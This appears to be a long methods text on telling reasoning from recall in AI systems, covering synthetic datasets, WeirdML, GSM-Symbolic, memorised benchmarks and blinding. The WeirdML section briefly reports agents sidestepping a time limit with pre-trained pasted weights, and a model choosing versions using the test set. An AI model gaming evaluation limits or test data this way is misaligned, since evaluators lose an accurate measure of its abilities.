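In the weighted-sum task, the columns are independent normal variables. The tester picks four that lie far apart, gives them the weights 2, 1, −1 and −2, and sets the label to the sign of the total. The boundary between the classes is flat, so a linear model suits the task, preferably one that drops useless columns. The simple averaging rule from the Gaussian example would be right about 87% of the time with all 64 columns and about 97% with the right four. A convolutional network that averages over positions does badly because averaging discards which column each value came from. It would do badly for the same reason on the grid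 whose class depends on two particular cells.

In the parity task, the label is the product of the signs of three columns, as described earlier. With 64 columns there are 41,664 possible sets of three, but 500 rows are enough to identify the right one.

In the points task, each row contains 32 points in a plane, in random order. The first 32 columns hold the points' horizontal coordinates, and the last 32 hold their vertical coordinates. The correlation between the two coordinates is 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. Each column has the same normal distribution in both classes, so no single column can be used to distinguish them.

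The best rule for this task follows from the density of a single point. For a point (*x*, *y*) with correlation *ρ*, the density is proportional to

exp(−(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (2(1 − *ρ*²))).

The logarithm of the ratio between the densities for *ρ* and −*ρ* is 2*ρxy*/(1 − *ρ*²), or 0.66*xy* when *ρ* is 0.3. The points are independent once the class is fixed, so these terms add, and the logarithm of the odds for the rising class is

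0.66 × (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*₃₂*y*₃₂).

The best design therefore applies one function to every point and adds up the results, which makes the order irrelevant. Networks for unordered sets have this form, and they learn the function efficiently because 500 rows supply 16,000 points. The ceiling is about 96%. A more general model that learns a separate weight for the product of each pair of columns has 2,016 weights and would reach about 86%. A convolution with a short window never covers both coordinates of the same point.

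The pattern task starts from random noise and adds four consecutive values at a random place in the row, wrapping round from the last column to the first if necessary. The values are 3, 3, −3, −3 in one class and 3, −3, 3, −3 in the other. Both patterns contain the same values, so again no single column helps. The best rule slides each pattern along the row, multiplies it by the values underneath, adds up the products, and merges the results from all positions into one number. This is a convolutional layer with two filters, followed by pooling. The rule is right more than 99% of the time.

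### Moving the columns

The pattern task also lets the tester check whether convolution's advantage depends on the order of the columns. The tester draws one random order for the 64 columns and applies it to every row in the training and test data. This removes no information, so the best achievable score stays the same. The expected scores of a fully connected network and a model based on products of two columns also stay the same, because neither model depends on which columns are neighbours. Convolution does, so it should lose its advantage.

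In a rough version of the convolutional design, the sum of the products of neighbouring columns is enough to classify about 94% of the original rows correctly. After the columns are reordered, only about two of the 64 neighbouring pairs, counting the last column with the first, are still neighbours on average, so the sum is almost entirely noise.

The table below rates each design on each task. "High" means close to the ceiling, and "low" means near 50%. The ratings are inferred from the structure of the data, so a tester should confirm them by training each design.

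| Design | Weighted sum | Parity | Points | Pattern | Pattern, columns reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | middling | low | low | low | low |
| Linear model with few columns | high | low | low | low | low |
| Products of three columns | low | high | low | low | low |
| Products of two columns | low | low | middling | middling | middling |
| One function for all points, then a sum | low | low | high | low | low |
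| Convolution, then pooling | low | low | low | high | low |
| **A reasoning system submits** | linear model | products of three | one function for all points | convolution | products of two |
| **A recalling system submits** | trees | trees | trees | trees | trees |

Trees do badly on most of these tables for the same reason they do badly on parity. In every task except the weighted sum, no column by itself helps to predict the label.

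A system can identify its task with little computation by comparing the two classes on the mean of each column and the correlation of each pair of columns. In the weighted-sum task, the means of four columns differ clearly. In the points task, the difference between the two correlation matrices has a stripe that links each column to the one 32 places further on. In the pattern task, the stripe links neighbouring columns. In the parity task, neither calculation reveals a difference between the classes, which is a reason to look at sets of three columns.

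With more data, a system could also undo the reordering. In 500 rows, the correlation between two former neighbours is too noisy to identify them reliably, but in several thousand it would be clear enough for the system to link the columns back into their original order and then use a convolution. A tester who marked that submission as a recalled design would be wrong. The tester should also not describe the reordered table as a sequence, because that would mislead a system that trusted the description into choosing a convolution.

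### Eight datasets for architecture search

Conventional architecture search had a similar problem with CIFAR-10, because researchers already knew what a good network for it looked like. Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, argue that developers may have tuned their methods towards those known solutions. They ran contests in which participants submitted a search program without knowing which datasets it would have to handle. Each program had 24 hours in total for three of these datasets.

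The organisers made some datasets that a person could solve easily once they recognised the data, and others that were almost impossible to solve without special tools. They also chose sizes that suggested ordinary images, such as 50,000 training examples to match CIFAR-10. When they asked participants to guess what the development datasets contained, most recognised the easy kind and nobody recognised the hard kind. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the best of seven standard convolutional networks, the search method PC-DARTS, random search among the same architectures, and the best contest entry.

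| Dataset | Input and label | Standard | PC-DARTS | Random | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | Three handwritten digits, one per colour channel; their sum | 94.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 95.1 |
| MultNIST | The same; last digit of their product | 94.0 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| CIFARTile | Four CIFAR-10 photographs; number of different classes | 51.3 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| Language | Four six-letter words drawn as pixels; which of ten languages | 94.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
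| Gutenberg | Three consecutive words drawn as pixels; which of six authors | 45.5 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.9 |
| Isabella | Five seconds of music as a spectrogram; which of four eras | 63.3 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| GeoClassing | Satellite photograph; which of ten countries | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Chesseract | Late chess position in 12 channels; who won, or a draw | 59.6 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 63.0 |

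Averaged over the eight datasets, PC-DARTS scores 80.3%, random search 80.4%, and DrNAS, another established method, 78.8%. On unfamiliar data, these search strategies were no better on average than picking architectures at random from the space their designers had defined. A second random search, in the space of a method called Bonsai-Net, reached 68.8% on Chesseract, higher than any Chesseract score in the table. This figure looks like an accident or an error, because the same search did worse than every other search method on the remaining seven datasets and was at chance on CIFARTile.

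The familiar ranking of standard networks did not hold either. AlexNet, a 2012 design that later networks have long surpassed on photographs, was the best of the seven on AddNIST, MultNIST and Gutenberg. On CIFARTile, which is made entirely of familiar photographs, the well-known VGG16 scored 24.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Architecture may not be the only reason, because Geada and colleagues trained all seven networks with the same settings and did not tune them, while the search methods used their own settings.

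AddNIST comes closest to a task with a known right answer. An expert would separate the three channels, apply one digit classifier to each, and add the results. If the classifier is right 99.7% of the time, it reads all three digits correctly 99.1% of the time. The best network any search found scored 97.9%. The gap of about one percentage point is too small to tell a system that understood the task from one that submitted a good general-purpose network.

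The other datasets show that familiar networks differ, but not that convolution is the wrong choice, because every standard network in the comparison was convolutional. The Language dataset would be worth testing with a non-convolutional model. Summing each image's pixels over the 24 letter positions gives a count of each letter, and a linear model on these counts might do well, since letter frequencies differ between languages.

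Jeong and colleagues later ran AgentNAS on these datasets without telling it what they were. The code for making the datasets and most of the data are now public, so a current language model may have been trained on text about all eight. Geada and colleagues expected their datasets to lose value in this way and called for a continuing supply of new ones. Changing the arithmetic in AddNIST, for example to the largest digit minus the smallest, takes one line of code.

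### An unfamiliar point cloud

In 2024 the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle gave three chatbots a task much like the points task above. Each example had 512 points in a plane, some tracing a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star and the rest noise. There were 1,000 training examples. Each chatbot had five attempts to write a program that named the shape, and saw the program's output after each attempt.

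GPT-4o used a one-dimensional convolution along the list of points, but the list had no meaningful order, so neighbouring points were random pairs. When the shapes varied in size, position and rotation, the network could not fit even the training data, so GPT-4o made it larger. When Ihle fixed the size, position and rotation, the same approach reached 78% accuracy. He then added one line of code that sorted the points from left to right, which gave their order some meaning, and accuracy rose to about 90%.

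Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a convolution, but its window covered a single point, so the network applied the same function to each point separately and then took the maximum over all points. This design is sound for an unordered set, and it reached about 95% on the fixed shapes, although Ihle disqualified the submission because it used the test set to choose among versions of the model. PointNet, a well-known network for point clouds, has the same form. Ihle thought it likely that Sonnet had seen the design somewhere, and the prompt made the association easy because it described the columns as coordinates of points. The success is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-4o's answer was also modelled on PointNet but lacked the property that makes PointNet work, as one would expect from partial recall.

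Sonnet's behaviour on the harder version is better evidence, because it changed its design in a useful direction in response to results. After three failures it abandoned its design, turned the points into an image by counting how many fell in each cell of a grid, and applied a two-dimensional convolution. The program overfitted, but it reached about 70% after Ihle improved the training procedure. On the fixed shapes, however, Sonnet later rotated every point in the training data by a different random amount. Rotating training images is a standard technique, but rotating each point separately destroyed the shapes. Test accuracy fell to 22%, which Sonnet put down to memorisation of the training data.

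### WeirdML

Ihle turned the idea into a benchmark, WeirdML, which now has 17 tasks. A model gets five submissions, each with two minutes on a modest graphics processor, and its score is its best test accuracy. Ihle has published details of six tasks and keeps the others secret.

In two pairs of these tasks, one version removes a shortcut that the other allows, while the form of the data stays nearly the same. When the shapes are fixed, a network can learn which places belong to which shape, but when they vary, it has to use the positions of the points relative to each other. In the other pair, a model has to put nine shuffled pieces of an image back in order. The easy version uses centred pictures of clothing, so the model can often place a piece without looking at the others. The hard version uses random sections of varied photographs, so the model has to compare the edges of the pieces.

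In the first version of WeirdML, GPT-4o averaged 69% on fixed shapes and 23% on varying ones, where chance is 20%. On the image pieces, its score fell from 37% to 11%, which is chance. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98% on fixed shapes and only 32% on varying ones. The models of that period could evidently exploit the shortcut and mostly failed without it. They also gained little from feedback. Ihle found that, for three models, five successive attempts were only slightly better than the best of five independent first attempts.

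Current models do far better. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark with 91.9%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 88.8%, according to The Aggregate Digest. In an earlier experiment with agents on WeirdML, Ihle calculated that the best score any model had reached on each task averaged 92.3%. There seems to be little room left for improvement, though 92.3% reflects the best scores so far, not the highest possible accuracy (the Bayes rate).

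The same experiment also tested how much access to the data helps. In the regular benchmark, a model writes its program without being able to explore the data first. Ihle let two models examine the training data and run their own trials before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 percentage points and reached 87.9%, while GPT-5.5, which had started higher, gained about three points and reached 88.3%. They rarely set new records on individual tasks but came close to the existing ones much more consistently. These results are consistent with the models adjusting their designs to evidence, but the agents could also use up to 20 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, and part of the gain may come from finding bugs. On a few tasks, both models avoided the two-minute limit by training a network beforehand and pasting its weights into the program as text. Ihle kept these results because his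 rules allowed this.

A high score on WeirdML shows that a model can build working solutions to unusual problems. It is weaker evidence about whether the model relied on recall, because each prompt describes the problem precisely. If the prompt states that the shapes vary in rotation, the model could recall a method that handles rotation. In the four-task family above, the model would have to discover such a fact from the data.

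### Small tasks for sequence architectures

Researchers who design language models also use synthetic tasks to compare architectures, because training a full-sized model for every idea costs too much. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential set of these tasks as part of a method called MAD, which trains small networks on artificial sequences that each test one ability. In one task, the sequence lists pairs of symbols, and when the first symbol of a pair appears again, the network has to produce the second. In another, it has to copy certain symbols in order and skip the noise between them. Others test how well it compresses information and memorises facts.

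These tasks favour different designs for reasons much like those in the four-task family. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, can find the returning symbol's partner directly by comparing the symbol with everything earlier in the sequence. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, so it loses pairs once there are more than the summary can hold. A tester could vary the number of pairs and the available memory, and check whether an AI system changes its choice of architecture accordingly.

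Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) took a similar approach in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*. One of his tasks gives the network a scrambled list of links between items and asks which item lies a certain number of steps further along. The tasks led him to a small addition he calls a Canon layer, which mixes each position's representation with those of the few positions before it. It roughly doubled the number of steps a transformer could follow and brought simpler architectures up to the level of stronger ones. The Canon layer is a short convolution, so the improvement came from adding a familiar component where the standard transformer lacks it.

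### Whether the rankings hold at larger scale

The best evidence that small tasks predict large-scale results comes from MAD. Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that architectures that scored better on the synthetic tasks tended to predict ordinary text better for the same amount of computation. The hybrid designs they had chosen using the small tasks outperformed the standard transformer and several rivals. This is a correlation among related architectures from one research group, and 7 billion parameters is small compared with current commercial models.

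Allen-Zhu confirmed some of his findings by training on real text, but he explains that this is hard to do at the size universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At that size, chance variation between training runs often hides the difference between two architectures. Synthetic tasks give clearer differences, but if they rank the architectures wrongly, a modest real-text experiment may be too noisy to show it.

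The ranking of architectures can change with the number of rows, even when the structure of the data stays the same. In the points task, the design that applies one function to all points beats the model with 2,016 separate weights by about ten percentage points at 500 rows. At 5,000 rows, the model with separate weights reaches about 94%, and the gap almost closes. A model built on the right assumption about the data needs fewer examples, so the assumption matters less when examples are plentiful. In the reordered pattern task, the same tenfold increase would make the column order recoverable, and convolution would become a viable choice again.

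None of this is a serious obstacle for a test of reasoning. The tester needs to know whether the system picked the design that suits the table it received, and can find out at that table's size. Transfer to larger scale matters if someone wants to use the result to predict how well the system would design real language models. In that case, the tester should at least run the candidate designs at two or three sizes and see whether their ranking changes.

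## Altering a known problem so that the remembered answer fails

A tester can take a problem that the system probably knows and change the details that determine its answer. Suppose a well-known exercise asks how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 15 pens. The answer is 12 × 8 − 15 = 81. The tester changes this to 14 boxes of 7 pens and 9 pens sold, which makes the answer 14 × 7 − 9 = 89. A system that answers 98 has left out the last step, and one that answers 107 has added the 9 instead of subtracting it. A system that answers 81 has probably remembered the original answer, because no obvious slip with the new numbers gives 81.

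An altered problem has the same topic, length and steps as the original, so a tester can compare a system's scores on the two without knowing how hard the problem is. A newly generated task has no original to compare it with. However, the alteration may make the problem harder or stranger, in which case even a system that had never seen the original would do worse on the altered version. Researchers have used such pairs mostly in mathematics, reading and the discovery of scientific laws, where the answer is a number, a name or an equation.

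### New numbers in an old question

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and added conditions, such as divisibility, that keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. For the last column, the researchers also added an irrelevant clause to each question.

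| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought some of the original questions might have been in the models' training text. They also proposed a stronger hypothesis, that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

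A later retest weakens the evidence for this drop. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they adjusted for this, the change remained significant in four models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact when comparing it with the 50 new sets, although a single question changes that score by one percentage point. They concede that their differences would not be significant under the alternative assumptions of one of their critics.

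Even a significant drop can have causes other than recall. One of the eight models, Phi-2, no longer did significantly worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its drop probably came from calculation errors. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. All the models they tested are small and old by current standards.

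A tester who writes templates can prevent part of this problem by drawing the new numbers from the same range as the old ones. But many combinations of small numbers violate a template's conditions, which is why Mirzadeh and colleagues widened their ranges.

### Random rewards and a memorised test

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt problems and making rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several researchers reported that Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, improved on public mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps, or it might have memorised the tests, so that training only made it easier to retrieve the answers.

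The first test used shortened problems from MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. One of them begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as published (it asks for how many *n* the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power) and then answered it correctly. Given the first 60% of each problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the model. Being good at mathematics doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of a question, so these results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised MATH-500.

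The researchers then wrote RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. The expressions use the four basic operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and checked it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts it had made before this training. With random rewards, its gains were small and erratic, and with inverted rewards its performance collapsed.

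Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains most of the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. This seems likely, but RandomCalculation does not closely match MATH-500. It contains bare arithmetic instead of word problems, and its reward gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. MATH-500 problems with new numbers would have made a better comparison. Some of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model learning the expected format, since the untrained model already scored much higher when the researchers removed the standard chat formatting. The later study *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the main conclusion. It found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo models, and random rewards improved accuracy on LiveMathBench only marginally.

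Anyone who generates such expressions should check that every step affects the answer. One of the printed examples has the answer 8,586.0004. Its two squares add up to 8,586, and the rest of the expression, which contains most of the computation, adds less than 0.0004. A model that ignored the rest would have earned almost the full reward.

### A clause that changes nothing

The last column of the table above comes from questions like this one. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

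Mirzadeh and colleagues took such errors as evidence that the models match patterns without understanding. However, the irrelevant clause doesn't change the solution, so a model that repeated the remembered steps of the original question would get the altered one right. The error must come from something more general, perhaps a tendency to use every number in a school problem. Adding an irrelevant clause is therefore of little use for detecting recall of a particular problem.

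Some of the drop is unrelated to the meaning of the clause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) compared its own distracting clauses with neutral ones of the same length. Llama 3.3 70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly with no added clause, 94.1% with a neutral clause containing no number, 89.8% with a neutral clause containing the distractor's number, and 78.0% with the distractor. Adding a neutral clause with a number therefore accounts for about 5 of the 17 points lost.

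Qu and Gomes also traced the failure to the stage inside the model where it chooses which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of 134 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, the model solved 51% of the questions it had failed. Doubling the output of about as many randomly chosen heads from other layers led it to solve only 19%. So in many cases the model was capable of solving the question, and the distractor caused it to fail.

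*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the clauses were arguably relevant. In one, a later review had turned three of a basketball player's three-pointers into two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant, and on those questions the three models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

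Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models cannot fully explain the difference. The choice of clauses evidently matters a great deal. The filter may also have made the test too easy, because it kept the clauses that one language model recognised as irrelevant, and other models probably find those easy to dismiss too. But with a more lenient filter, which kept 36% of the clauses, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. There is little reason to think the best models of 2026 still have the weakness Mirzadeh and colleagues described, at least in school arithmetic.

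### Changed rules and physical laws

Changing a rule makes the remembered answer wrong even if everything else stays the same. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) kept the GSM8K questions but gave the signs +, −, × and ÷ new meanings. They stated these meanings in the prompt and varied them from question to question. If *a* + *b* now means 2*a* − *b*, for example, then 5 + 3 is 7, and a model that answers 8 has applied the usual rule.

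Under this design, a model that gives the original GSM8K solution may have remembered it or worked it out with ordinary arithmetic. Changing the numbers as well would separate the two cases. For example, if the tester redefined subtraction in the altered pen problem, a model that used ordinary arithmetic would answer 89, and one that remembered the original exercise would answer 81.

The altered questions were hard for the small models in the study, which had 2 to 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B solved 18% of them after seeing two worked examples, and 44% after training with the researchers' method, in which the model writes out the calculation as a graph and a computer executes it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had to do the unfamiliar arithmetic itself and solved only 24%. The low scores could therefore reflect the difficulty of calculating with strange rules as much as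 any reliance on memory.

NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which an AI agent chooses experiments in a simulated world to find the law that governs it. The laws are modified versions of real ones, with consistent units. In an example from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), gravity weakens with distance *r* as 1/*r*^1.5 instead of 1/*r*².

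An agent can detect this change with two measurements. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force to 25% of its original value, but in the altered world it reduces the force to 1/2^1.5, or about 35%. If the agent still submits 1/*r*², it either did not make the measurements or ignored the result, and either way the law came from memory. An agent that submits 1/*r*^1.7 has made a different kind of mistake, since no textbook contains that law.

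The score has to distinguish the altered law from the remembered one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran several models on all 324 NewtonBench tasks and scored the submitted laws in two ways. Gemini 4 Argon judged whether each law had the right mathematical form, regardless of its constants, and a separate calculation measured the error of the law's predictions. Prediction error alone can make a remembered law look good. With a suitable constant, 1/*r*² stays within 19% of 1/*r*^1.5 while the distance doubles, so an agent that tested only a narrow range of distances could mistake the familiar law for a reasonable fit.

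Agents may also learn to expect altered laws. If every law in a test differs from the textbook version, an agent can improve its score by distrusting textbooks, without measuring more carefully. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) guards against this by using ordinary physics in the first of its 15 basic simulated scenes and changing one law in each of the others. An agent that reports an anomaly in the first scene is guessing. A larger share of unaltered scenes would make the check more reliable, because an agent that always reports an anomaly is still right in 14 of the 15 scenes.

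The agent may also discover a new law but not give it as its final answer. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* found that agents often fail to select the best of the candidate laws they have produced. A tester should therefore check all the candidates before concluding that an agent produced only the familiar law.

### Rewritten equations

A milder alteration keeps the law and changes which quantity the system has to predict. Newton's law of gravity gives the force *F* between two masses as *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The tester can instead ask for the distance, √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). *LLM-SRBench* (2025) does this with 100 physics equations from an older benchmark. A program picks one of the input variables and solves the equation for it, and a language model writes a description of the new problem. The system has to find the equation from this description and a table of numbers.

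A system can solve such a problem by remembering the original law and rearranging it. The description helps by stating what each variable means. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark, acknowledges that rewritten equations can keep recognisable algebraic features and that the descriptions can provide useful prior information. Success on these problems therefore shows that the system did more than recite a formula, but not that it inferred the law from the data.

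*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the other 128 of the benchmark's 239 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. In a made-up example, a population *N* might grow at the rate *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) + *b*√*N*. The first term is the standard equation for growth towards a limit *K*, and the second is new. A system that relies on memory will submit only the first term, and its predictions will be too low by *b*√*N*, or by whatever remains of that error after it fits *r* and *K* to the data. The tester can recognise this pattern of error, and should make *b* large enough that adjusting the constants can't hide it.

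### Fictitious names in place of real ones

The most thorough study of twins so far, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), concerns reading. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and quantities with invented ones. The article on the Apollo programme, for example, becomes one on a space programme that never existed. This gives 1,200 factual questions and 12,000 fictitious ones.

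Replacing details consistently takes a lot of work. If an article states that 14 casualties comprised 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers have to add up too. Dates have to stay in order, and lifespans have to be realistic. An AI system drafted the rules and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. They had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models, with 95.7% on the factual questions and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate was 1.8 times as high on the fictitious questions. Anthropic has released stronger models since. The other models' overall scores fell by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo 3 7B Instruct on questions requiring inferences that are neither arithmetical nor about time. Longer reasoning did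 not close the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 3.1 points when it reasoned briefly and 4.4 when it reasoned at length.

The drop was concentrated in questions whose answer changed with the replacement. When these questions required reasoning, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same. The documents were equally strange in both cases, so this is some evidence against the idea that strange documents are simply harder to understand.

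The effect doesn't seem to be specific to reasoning, though. GPT-OSS-120B lost 8.0 points on reasoning questions with changed answers and 7.8 on questions that only required it to find a changed answer in the text. The models may have memorized some of the factual answers, or they may be worse at producing an unfamiliar name or number. Mistakes in the generated answer keys would also lower these scores in particular.

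Replacing only some of the names in an article also leaves familiar people doing things that contradict the model's training data. When Tighidet and colleagues increased the share of replaced names, accuracy declined until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. A tester who wants to measure the effect of familiarity alone should replace every name.

### What a wrong answer reveals

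When models got fictitious questions wrong, they almost never gave the factual answer, as they often would have if they had stuck to remembered answers. On failed reasoning questions with changed answers, they gave the factual answer between 1.0% and 3.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these matches may be accidental, because the new numbers are close to the old ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the factual questions and can solve any question from the text with probability *p*. Its factual accuracy is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. There are two possibilities for the fictitious questions:

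- If the model sticks to its remembered answers, it gets those questions wrong, and its accuracy falls to (1 − *m*)*p*. The drop equals *m*, and each lost point is a copied answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4 points and made errors on 7.7% of the fictitious questions, so about 44% of its errors should be factual answers. The actual figure was 2%.
- If the model notices that the document is unfamiliar and relies on the text, its accuracy is *p*. The drop is *m*(1 − *p*), and no answers are copied. With *p* at 92.3%, the model would have had to remember 44% of the factual answers to produce a drop of 3.4 points.

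The small number of copied answers is therefore good evidence that the models do not keep giving remembered answers when the text contradicts them, but it does not show that they worked out the factual answers without memory. But a model that relied on the text whenever a document looked unfamiliar should also have done worse on questions whose answer stayed the same, and most models showed no significant drop on those questions. Neither version of the calculation fits all the results.

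Giving the original answer to an altered problem is much stronger evidence of recall than a drop in the average score. If an unrelated mistake has a 1% chance of producing the original answer, and a system that recalls the original almost always gives it, a single match is nearly 100 times as likely under recall as under an unrelated mistake. A drop of a few points can just as easily come from larger numbers, unfamiliar words or a faulty answer key, and a tester who relies on it has to correct for difficulty. Before using an altered problem, the tester should work out which answers common mistakes would produce and change the numbers again if one of them matches the original answer.

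In a design task, a system that relies on recall may submit a design that suits the original dataset but not its altered twin. Such a design is stronger evidence of recall when it is more specific. A residual network submitted for an altered version of CIFAR-10 is weak evidence, since the system might propose one for almost any set of images. Suppose instead that the row order in a well-known Kaggle contest revealed the labels, and that the published solutions exploited this. The tester can shuffle the rows, which removes the leak and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. If the system's first program still uses the row number as a feature, it has very likely recalled a published solution. If it then drops the feature after its tests show that the row number no longer predicts anything, it has also responded to evidence.

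The same approach works for other design tasks, such as optimisation problems whose best solution the tester has moved, or programs that must run fast on unusual input sizes. The tester should first train or run the known solution on both the original and the altered version. If that solution still does well on the altered version, a system that submits it may simply have chosen well.

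## Hiding the task's identity and checking whether the system recognises it

A tester can also try to keep the system from recognising the task by withholding names and descriptions that would identify it, which is called blinding. Generated data needs blinding too, even though its rows are new. For example, a system given a new table of Madelon's well-known size may guess the generator and choose a Gaussian kernel from memory. A description can have a similar effect without naming a dataset, as Ihle's did when it pointed the chatbots towards PointNet.

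### What gives a task away

| Clue | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name | "CIFAR-10" in the prompt, the README file or a code comment | Use one neutral label everywhere |
| Column and class names | "Glucose"; "yes" and "no" | Number the columns and classes |
| Shape and number of rows | 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels | Choose a size that no well-known dataset has |
| Number of classes | 26, which suggests letters | Generate a different number or merge classes |
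| Metric | Error on distances below 8 ångströms, which suggests proteins | Call it "score" and state whether lower is better |
| File paths and error messages | A folder called "chess_endgames" | Copy the files to a neutral folder and hide the loading code |
| Reference score | The published record for the dataset | Leave it out |
| Values | Dates, postcodes, customer numbers | Remove identifying columns and rescale the others |

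An agent may read text from many places, so changing the main prompt is not enough to hide the task. In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues replaced the README with a minimal description and put the same neutral label in the prompts of the agents that write the code and plan the search. Their prompt templates also have slots for the data folder and a baseline score, and either could identify a public dataset. The tester should also turn off internet access, because the agent may be able to find a public table by searching for a few distinctive values.

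The size of the data can also serve as a decoy, as in the eight architecture-search datasets. A decoy hides the real task but suggests a particular familiar design. This helps a tester see whether the system moves beyond that design, but a neutral size is better for measuring what the system does without a cue.

Some ways of hiding a task's identity also change the task. Shuffling the columns of a table makes it harder to recognise, but in the pattern task it also removes the advantage of convolution. Small random changes to the values usually have little effect on the task. In the Gaussian task, adding noise with a standard deviation equal to 1% of each column's lowers the best achievable accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

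*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) applies several of these remedies to published health and employment data. The researchers renamed the variables, slightly changed the numbers and removed identifying columns. They then checked whether the models' answers still identified the sources. For the first group of models, they read the answers for names of the original studies or references to their findings. For a later group of stronger models, they searched only for the names, which would miss a model that repeated a known finding without naming the study.

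The tester can check recognition in three ways: ask the system what the data is, ask for its best design or settings without giving it any data, and read its reasoning for the names of known benchmarks. The tester should ask what the data is only after the system has submitted its design, since asking earlier would encourage it to look for a match. The tester can also ask in a new conversation that contains only the task description. If the system names the right dataset there, the description revealed the task's identity, whereas if it does so only after working with the data, the data revealed it.

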